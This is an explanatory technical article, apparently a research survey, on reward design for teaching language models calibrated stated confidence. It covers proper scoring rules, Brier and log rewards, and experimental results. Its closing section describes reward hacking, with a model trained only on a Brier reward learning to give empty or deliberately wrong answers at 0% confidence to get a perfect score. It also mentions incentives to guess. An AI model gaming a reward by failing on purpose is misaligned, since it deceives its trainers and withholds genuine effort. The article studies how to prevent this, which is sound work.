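# Reward design for teaching language models calibrated verbalized confidence

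## Stated confidence, calibration and proper scoring

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a language model writes with its answer, as in "I am 80% confident that…" or "Confidence: 80%". Because it is ordinary text, a reader doesn't need access to the probabilities that the model computes internally. A doctor could use it to decide whether to check a suggested diagnosis, and software could use it to send doubtful questions to a stronger model or to a person. The number helps only if it matches how often the answers are right, and language models have tended to put it too high. Developers can try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each response and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and its formula determines which stated number gets the highest reward.

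*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests fifteen language models, gives this sample question: find the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456, and round to a whole number. A model might reply "85. Confidence: 70%." The stated confidence, c, is then 0.70. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4 and the product is about 85.4. The answer is right, so the outcome, y, is 1. A model that rounded the root to 29.445 too early would use 5 as the digit and answer 107, and y would be 0. For forecasts of events, y is 1 if the event happened. The probability that the answer is right, given the information available to the model, is p. Nobody observes p directly, but ideally c would equal it.

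### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. This can be judged only over many answers, not from a single one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) defines calibration formally as the condition that, for every v between 0 and 1, the share of correct answers among those with c = v equals v. Matching average confidence to average accuracy is not enough, since a model could be far too confident in half of its answers and far too doubtful of the other half.

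Even the strict condition is weaker than it seems. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that gets everything wrong and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error. In the less extreme example below, three imaginary models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in their stated confidence.

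| Answer | y | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 90% |

Model A always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B is also calibrated (four of its five answers at 80% are right, and two of its five at 40%), and its confidence also shows which answers to check first. Model C is wildly overconfident about its four wrong answers, but it states 90% for those and 95% for the right ones. Its discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is therefore perfect. A user who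 knows this pattern can easily correct for C's miscalibration by reading 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong", but relabelling can't help with A because it gives every answer the same confidence.

### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

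ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average c in bin − share right in bin|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn. With their ten equal-width bins, all of model C's answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 93% and accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is 0.33. With a separate bin for each stated value, the ECE is 0.39.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher c than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every stated confidence would not change it.

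The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², and 0 is perfect. It responds to calibration and discrimination together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart, in a split that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between a stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. It measures error, so smaller is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each stated confidence and the share right overall, so it grows as the model sorts its answers into groups with different success rates. Uncertainty is the overall share right times the overall share wrong, which stated confidence cannot affect. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended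 this decomposition to all strictly proper scores (defined below) for outcomes with any finite number of values.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per stated value | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The uncertainty term is also the score a model gets by always stating the overall success rate, as model A does. Stated confidence improves on that baseline only when resolution exceeds reliability. Model C scores much worse than the baseline despite its perfect ordering.

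*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a case similar to C's in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated in advance its chance of settling each one. (This is confidence in a future attempt, not in an answer already written, but the measures are the same.) On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617 and the model solved nine, a rate of 0.103. ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, against about 0.09 for a forecaster who always stated the true success rate. But AUROC was 0.714, about the same as model B's. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, so its forecasts were of some use for deciding what to try first but very poor as probabilities. With nine successes the AUROC is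 a rough estimate, and the model kept only problems it put at 50% or higher, so the test doesn't cover forecasts below 50%.

A Brier score alone does not measure calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by Brier score and conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. But Gemini and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, both have scores that round to 0.103, and a gap that small could come from either the calibration term or the refinement term of the score.

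### Rewarding only correct answers

The standard reward for training models to reason pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a program can check the answer against a reference. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write any reward of this general type as a pair of functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Here f is always 1 and g always 0, so the expected reward is

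p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and c does not appear in it. A wrong answer at 99% costs no more than a wrong answer at 5%.

The training algorithm does not supply the missing incentive. Most of the experiments discussed below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average. The standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from, as *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and three responses in a group of eight are right. Each right response then has an advantage of 0.625 before any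 division, and each wrong one has −0.375, whatever confidence they state.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of these paragraphs, and they asked the model for its confidence only at test time. After training, accuracy was 63.0%, ECE 0.37, Brier score 0.37 and AUROC 0.50, the same figures a model would get by stating 100% confidence after every answer. Before training, accuracy was 39.7% and ECE 0.53. ECE presumably fell because confidence stayed high while accuracy rose towards it. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

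Tan and colleagues had their models state a confidence during training, but the correctness-only reward still tended to leave them more overconfident than the seven confidence-dependent rewards placed on the same scale. The formula alone does not predict this, because a reward that ignores the stated confidence c pushes it neither up nor down. The more likely explanation is that the models were already overconfident and nothing in training corrected this.

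Large commercial models can show a similar gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions. The audit does not connect either result to a training reward.

The same reward also encourages guessing. If a model may decline to answer and declining earns 0, answering is better whenever p is above zero, because it earns p on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes about the right answer, some answer beats abstaining if the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is correct, because at least one must then have a positive chance. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini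 answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%.

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds a threshold t. Under the correctness-only reward, t is 0. Penalizing wrong answers can raise t above 0.

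### Proper scoring rules

The model has no incentive to state c accurately unless the reward depends on c, but the most obvious such reward, minus the absolute difference between c and y, fails. If p is 0.7, stating 70% earns −0.42 on average while stating 100% earns −0.30, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier, writing about weather forecasts in 1950, was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected value than c = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected value. Statisticians mostly treat scores as penalties to minimize, as Waghmare and Ziegel do, but reinforcement learning maximizes rewards, and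 all the rewards below follow that convention. The Brier reward is therefore −(c − y)².

Its strict properness takes three lines to prove. The model is right with probability p and earns −(1 − c)², or wrong with probability 1 − p and earns −c²:

Expected reward = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

= −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain c, and −(c − p)² is zero at c = p and negative everywhere else.

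If p is 0.7, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 70%, −0.25 for 90% and −0.30 for 100%. Misreporting lowers the average reward by the squared distance between the stated confidence and p, so a model restricted to whole percentages does best by stating the one nearest p. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *ConfTuner* for a training loss computed over the tokens 0 to 100. Under that loss, a model that is right with probability 0.667 should write 67.

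The log reward, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. The correctness-only reward is proper in a trivial sense, because every stated confidence earns the same expected reward, whether or not it is honest. Strictness matters in training because a reward that is proper but not strictly proper may not favor honest reports over others.

### What p refers to

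The proof takes p, the probability that an answer is correct, as given. This probability is relative to a predictor with limited information or computation. As Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote, the grade is fixed once the model has written its answer, but such a predictor may still be uncertain what the grade will be. The third decimal of √867 does not vary, so without those limits the probability that "85" is correct would be 1 and a stated 70% would be a mistake. One can think of p as the share of correct answers among all the cases that look alike to the model, with evidence of the same strength and the same doubts along the way. Each answer has its own p, so "85" and "107" have different values even when the same model produces both.

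In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast news events that have already happened, showing it only articles from before a cutoff date. One question is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or an end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026, given evidence up to January 15. The trainers already know the outcome y, but the right confidence c is still whatever the January evidence supports.

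Models A and B from the ten-answer table can then both be honest. If A cannot distinguish between its answers, p is 0.6 for each of them and 60% is the correct report. B can separate its answers into a better and a worse group, with p values of 0.8 and 0.4. Neither model can gain by stating different numbers, yet under the Brier reward B earns −0.20 per answer and A earns −0.24. The difference is B's resolution, so a model in training can raise this reward both by reporting p honestly and by learning to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

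## Choosing between the log and Brier scores

The Brier reward and the log reward (ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one) have the same best report, c = p. The choice between them matters because, in practice, training stops short of that report. Runs may last only a few hundred steps, a model can only estimate p roughly, and the algorithm compares only the few confidences it samples. The two rules differ considerably in how much reward a model loses by missing p.

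### What a misreport costs

Under the Brier reward a misreport costs (c − p)² on average. For the log reward, subtracting what c earns on average from what an honest report earns gives

Loss = [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] − [p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)]

= p ln(p ÷ c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − c))

This quantity is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true and the stated probability. It is zero when c = p and positive otherwise. The table gives both losses for an answer with p = 0.7.

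| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0.090 | infinite |

Losses can be compared only within a column, since doubling a reward doubles its losses without changing the best report. Reports of 50% and 90% have the same Brier loss because each is 20 points from 70%, but the log loss at 90% is almost twice that at 50%. The difference between the scores grows towards the end of the scale, where going from 90% to 99% roughly doubles the Brier loss but multiplies the log loss by five.

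For small errors, the log loss is close to (c − p)² ÷ [2p(1 − p)]. The denominator shrinks as p nears 0 or 1, so the same gap produces a larger loss there. A model that states 54% when p is 0.50 has a log loss of 0.003, while one that states 99% when p is 0.95 has a log loss of 0.041, about thirteen times as much, although both are four points too high. The Brier loss is 0.0016 in both cases. The better choice depends on the use. Someone who relies on a stated 99% expects one failure in a hundred and gets five, whereas few decisions depend on the difference between 50% and 54%.

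The Brier reward cannot fall below −1, but the log reward has no lower bound. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81 under Brier and −2.30 under log. At 99% confidence the rewards are −0.98 and −4.61, and at 99.9% they are −1.00 and −6.91. At 100% the log reward is minus infinity, so developers who use it clip the stated confidence c to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 before computing the reward.

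These shapes affect what a model learns from a group of sampled responses. Suppose four forecasts of an event were 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the event happened. The log rewards are −3.00, −2.30, −1.61 and −0.92, evenly spaced because each doubling of the forecast adds ln 2. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, leaves advantages of −1.04, −0.35, 0.35 and 1.04. The Brier advantages are −0.22, −0.13, 0.04 and 0.32. The gap between the advantages for 5% and 10% is as large as the gap between those for 20% and 40% under the log reward, but only a third as large under the Brier reward.

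### Weight functions and the beta family

Log and Brier are two members of a large class. For any smooth proper rule, the expected reward changes with c at the rate

(p − c) × w(c)

where w is a weight function that is never negative. The Brier reward has w(c) = 2 and the log reward has w(c) = 1 ÷ [c(1 − c)]. Because p − c is zero at c = p, positive weights of any shape leave p as the best report. They determine only how steeply the expected reward climbs towards p from each value of c. The loss from a misreport is the sum of |q − p| × w(q) over all the values q that lie between p and c.

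One can read each q as a decision threshold, such as the confidence below which software sends an answer to a human reviewer. Reporting c instead of p causes a wrong decision only if q falls between them. The weight w(q) is how much the rule counts mistakes at that threshold. Brier weights all thresholds equally, while log gives a threshold of 99% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%.

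The beta family, which Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen introduced in 2005, lets a developer set these weights with two parameters:

w(q) ∝ q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1)

When α = β = 1, the weights are uniform and the rule is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Setting both to 0 gives the log score's weights. Larger equal values concentrate the weight near 50%, and unequal values shift it to one side. The table shows the weights for the five rules that Turtel and colleagues compared, including the spherical score. That score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(c² + (1 − c)²). Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

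| Rule | Weight at 1% | at 10% | at 50% | at 90% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 101 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.67 | 3.44 | 0.28 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.002 | 3.14 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, but over much of the scale it barely distinguishes good reports from bad ones. Stating 60% when p is 0.50 lowers the expected reward by 0.014, but stating 15% when p is 0.05 lowers it by only about 0.00005, a difference that sampling noise can easily swamp in a short training run.

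### The log reward in use

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log reward to train small open models to state confidence in their answers to trivia questions. It describes the task as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answers a question from the TriviaQA dataset. It then takes that answer as part of its input and writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence. Training applies the reward only to the number, so the model can't learn to raise its reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0.

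A program marks an answer right if its words overlap enough with a reference answer. The researchers clipped c to the range 0.001 to 0.999, rescaled the rewards to between −1 and 1, and gave badly formatted replies a reward of −3. They updated the model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

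On this coarse scale, stating 10 earns a higher expected log reward than stating 9 only if p exceeds about 0.978. This is because a stated 10 counts as 99.9% after clipping, so the penalty for a wrong answer, before rescaling, is 6.9 at 10 and only 2.3 at 9. Under the Brier reward, the threshold would be 0.95, halfway between 0.9 and 1.

The researchers tested the method on several models and datasets. In the table, "before" means the untrained model with the same prompt.

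| Model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | MedQA (medical) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
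| Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The first row shows the main result, where accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, and training spread its reports over the scale. Discrimination rose sharply for all five models on TriviaQA, but calibration improved less evenly. Qwen-2.5-3B ended with the best AUROC in the table but an ECE of 0.15, so its confidence scores ranked the answers well but were still fairly inaccurate as probabilities. The last two rows are for the model trained only on TriviaQA. Its calibration carried over partly to medical questions but not to common-sense ones.

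The team also trained Llama-3-8B on QAMPARI, where each question has several answers and the model states a confidence for each. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69.

Comparison with a trained probe gives a sense of how much room was left to improve calibration. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, it had a slightly lower ECE than the log-trained Llama-3-8B (0.019 against 0.023), and it was also better calibrated on the other four models. On the unfamiliar medical questions, the probe's ECE was higher than the trained model's (0.21 against 0.11).

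Bani-Harouni and colleagues show that training with a log reward can make a model's reported confidence calibrated without making its answers worse. They did not train a matching model with the Brier reward, so a developer cannot use their results to choose between the two rules.

### Five rules on the same forecasting questions

In August 2026 Turtel and colleagues published a direct comparison of the five rules above. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. Here c is the probability that the event happens. Each training run used one rule and kept everything else the same, including the starting model, the 200 training steps and the eight forecasts sampled per question. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, to keep each rule's scale. In testing,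 they sampled five forecasts per question.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
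| None (base model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always stated that rate would have a Brier score of 0.204. Every trained model improved on the base model, and Beta(8,8) helped least. This is consistent with its weights, because most of these events did not happen and the rule hardly responds below 10%, where many of the forecasts belong. The log and Brier models each did best on the score used to train them, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005. The significance tests on Brier scores compare each trained model with the base model, not the rules with one another.

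The ranking also depends on how many forecasts are used per question. With a single forecast, the Beta(2,8) model narrowly led on Brier score, log score and ECE. With the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model led on both Brier and log score.

Most of these figures come from one training run per rule, and chance in a run can easily produce gaps this small. For log and Brier alone, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds:

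| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The Brier reward's lead in AUROC disappeared, and the log reward did slightly better even on the Brier score. The log reward's advantage in calibration was larger, but the runs overlapped, with an ECE of 0.063 for the worst log run and 0.059 for the best Brier run.

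A further analysis suggests that the two rewards reach similar scores in different ways. It divides the improvement over the base model into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts follow evidence that bears on the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The table shows each part as a percentage of the base model's Brier score, and positive values are improvements.

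| Training reward | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The Brier-trained model gained more from better use of evidence and less from steadier forecasts than the log-trained model did. This contrast also appeared in the three-seed comparison, where the Brier reward's information gain was 2.5 points larger, and its noise and bias contributions were 2.3 and 1.2 points smaller. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts, and their sums differ from the observed improvements by one or two points.

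If the Brier-trained model's forecasts are noisier than the log-trained model's, averaging several of them should help it more, because averaging removes noise but cannot add information. Consistent with this, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. Someone who acts on a single forecast would have more reason to value the log-trained model's steadier forecasts.

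It is less clear why the rewards had these effects. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much text per response as the log-trained one, so the extra information may come from longer reasoning. The runs also used different amounts of computation, and the researchers used the same training settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each. Because the study used only one model and one set of news questions, its results are better evidence that the choice of proper rule can matter than that any particular rule is best.

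### Properness or a better gradient

Comparing proper rules with one another cannot show whether properness itself helps. A reward that varies with confidence gives the training algorithm more detailed feedback than a plain 1 or 0 for correctness, and that alone might explain the gains. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of properness from that of detailed feedback. The method lets the model reason, then scores the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, rather than training written confidence. Because the score is a smooth function of these probabilities, the researchers can compute directly how to adjust all of them at once. They call this a dense gradient.

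As a control, they replaced the Brier score with the linear score 2u − 1, where u is the probability given to the correct answer. Training still has direct access to the probabilities, but the score is improper. With two options, it is a rescaled version of the absolute-difference reward, so it also favors certainty about whichever answer seems more likely.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on two tasks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and GSM8K-Verify asks whether a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem is correct. They measured discrimination by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff, so lower is better. Training with the Brier score gave a lower area than training with the linear score in three of the four combinations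 of model and task, by 0.104 to 0.135, and there was no difference in the fourth. Accuracy did not differ reliably in any of the four.

For Qwen3-0.6B on MMLU-Pro, the area was 0.605 for GRPO with a correctness reward, 0.548 for the linear score and 0.444 for the Brier score. Moving to the linear score, which is dense but improper, closed about a third of the gap between GRPO and Brier, and making the score proper closed the rest. On MMLU-Pro, the two models were also at least 99% sure of 61% to 69% of their wrong answers after training with GRPO, compared with about 1% or less with Brier.

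The same study has the clearest case of the log score outperforming the Brier score as a reward. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K-Verify, log training gave a lower area under the risk–coverage curve (by 0.037) and a lower Brier score (by 0.024) than Brier training, and both differences appeared in all three training runs. The Brier-trained model had become saturated, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 on nearly everything, including confidence of at least 99% on 92% of its wrong answers. The other three combinations of model and dataset showed no reliable difference.

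A likely explanation is how models produce probabilities. A model computes an unbounded number z and converts it to u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). If the model gives probability u to something false, a small increase in z changes the log reward at the rate −u and the Brier reward at the rate −2u²(1 − u). At u = 0.99 these rates are −0.99 and −0.02, so the Brier score provides almost no gradient to correct a confidently wrong model, while the log score still provides a strong one. Other settings also matter. In training with the Brier score, removing a penalty that kept the model's reasoning close to its original style cut the share of wrong answers given with 99% confidence or more from 92% to 31%.

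This argument applies only partly to written confidence. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a number, and the update depends on how the rewards for different numbers compare. After a wrong answer, the reward for 90% is higher than the reward for 99% by 0.17 under Brier and by 2.30 under log, so the Brier reward still favors the lower number. The risk under both rules is that a saturated model writes 99% every time, which leaves no rewards for other numbers to compare.

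A linear rule can easily be mistaken for a proper one, so it is also worth checking properness. *REHEARSE* (2025) compares a log rule with a "symmetric linear" rule, which it calls strictly proper, in a confidence game for language models. The linear rule adds c − 1/k for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and 1/k is the chance of guessing correctly. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k). This is highest at 100% confidence whenever p is above one half, so the rule is improper. ECE differed between the two rules by only 0.011 on average, which suggests that something other than the formula produced most of the calibration. Because one of the rules is improper, the result is not evidence that all proper rules work equally well.

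### Training on the Brier score without sampling

Developers can also train a model directly on these scores, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is the right tool when a developer observes only the outcome of the action taken. When the label is known, direct training on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling. Direct training therefore suits confidence in a finished answer, because the grade y determines the score for every confidence the model could have stated.

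ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence token i from 0 to 100 and minimizes the average Brier penalty over all of them:

Loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward estimates the same quantity from samples. A log version would fail without clipping, because a model always gives the token "100" some probability, and any such probability makes the loss infinite when the answer is wrong.

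Training used 2,000 examples from HotpotQA and took about four minutes on four GPUs. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, Llama's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Accuracy fell slightly in most cases, for example from 36% to 33% for Llama on HotpotQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also found uneven results across models with a different scoring rule and algorithm, so the starting model may matter as much as the score.

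### Which rule for confidence alone

When a developer trains only the confidence and leaves the answers fixed, the direct comparisons slightly favour the log reward. It had better average calibration over three forecasting runs, and it did better in the one clear comparison in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, although those concerned answer probabilities rather than written numbers. It is the natural choice when a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is much worse than one given with 70%, such as when software acts without review on every answer above a high confidence threshold. Its drawbacks are that the developer has to choose a clipping limit and that penalties are occasionally very large, including for right answers that a grader marks wrong.

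The Brier reward is easier to use because it needs no clipping, permits reports of 0% and 100%, and limits the penalty for any single answer. It suits uses in which thresholds all along the confidence scale matter about equally, and the forecasting results give some reason to try it where a system averages several reports. The limit on the penalty matters more when the reward also includes a term for correctness, as in the method of Damani and colleagues, because a calibration penalty of at most 1 can never outweigh a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

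## Rewarding correct answers and calibration together

A proper scoring rule is a safe reward only while the answer stays fixed. If training can also change the answer, the easiest way for a model to get a perfect score is to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0% confidence. This earns 0 under the Brier reward, which is the maximum. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 70% earns −0.21 on average, and only an answer that is certain to be correct can also earn 0. The log reward has the same flaw, since ln(1 − 0) is also 0.

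Models do learn this strategy. Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA for correctness alone, then trained it further with only the Brier reward, applied to the whole response. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

### How large a bonus is needed

The obvious repair is to add a bonus, λ, for a right answer, which makes the reward λy − (c − y)². The bonus adds λp to the expected reward whatever confidence the model states, so the best report is still c = p. An honest model then earns λp − p(1 − p) on average. With λ = 1 this is

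p − p(1 − p) = p²

Damani and colleagues call training with this reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns 1 at 100% confidence and 0 at 0% confidence, while a wrong one earns −1 at 100% and 0 at 0%. When the model states its probability of being right, p, as its confidence, its expected reward rises with p. A deliberate error has p = 0 and earns nothing, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability of being right.

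Other scores need a separate check. Let f(c) and g(c) again be the rewards for right and wrong answers, now with the bonus included in f. An honest model earns

W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

and the slope of W is

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

The bracketed term is the derivative of the expected reward with respect to stated confidence c, at c = p. Under a proper rule, reporting c = p maximizes the expected reward, so this derivative is zero and W′(p) = f(p) − g(p). Answers that are more likely to be correct therefore get a higher expected reward as long as a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every stated confidence.

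For a bonus λ and a penalty S(c, y), this condition becomes

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

With the Brier penalty, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. Its maximum is 1, at p = 0, so a bonus of 1 is the smallest that always works. With the log penalty, the left side is ln((1 − p) ÷ p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

Tan and colleagues extend this result to any smooth pair of reward functions. They call a reward non-hackable if it favors both honest confidence and the best available answer, and they prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this. First, f′(c) = (1 − c) w(c) and g′(c) = −c w(c) for some nonnegative weight function w, which is the condition for a proper rule. Second, f must be at least as large as g as c approaches 0. It then stays at least as large at every confidence level, because f never falls and g never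 rises as c increases. If w is positive everywhere, c = p is the only optimal report, and the expected reward strictly increases with p. Averaging threshold rewards over many thresholds, with a constant bonus if needed, produces the same family.

### Break-even points

If the bonus is too small, deliberate errors earn a higher expected reward than real attempts on some questions but not on others. A model that can be right with probability p can also lower its success rate to any value below p by sometimes writing nonsense, but it does best by either trying its hardest or failing completely. This is because the slope of W, f(p) − g(p), never decreases, so W is convex and its highest value between 0 and p lies at one of the two ends. It is therefore enough to compare W(p) with 0, the reward for a deliberate error.

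Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier term, so that the reward is y − 2(c − y)². An honest answer now earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

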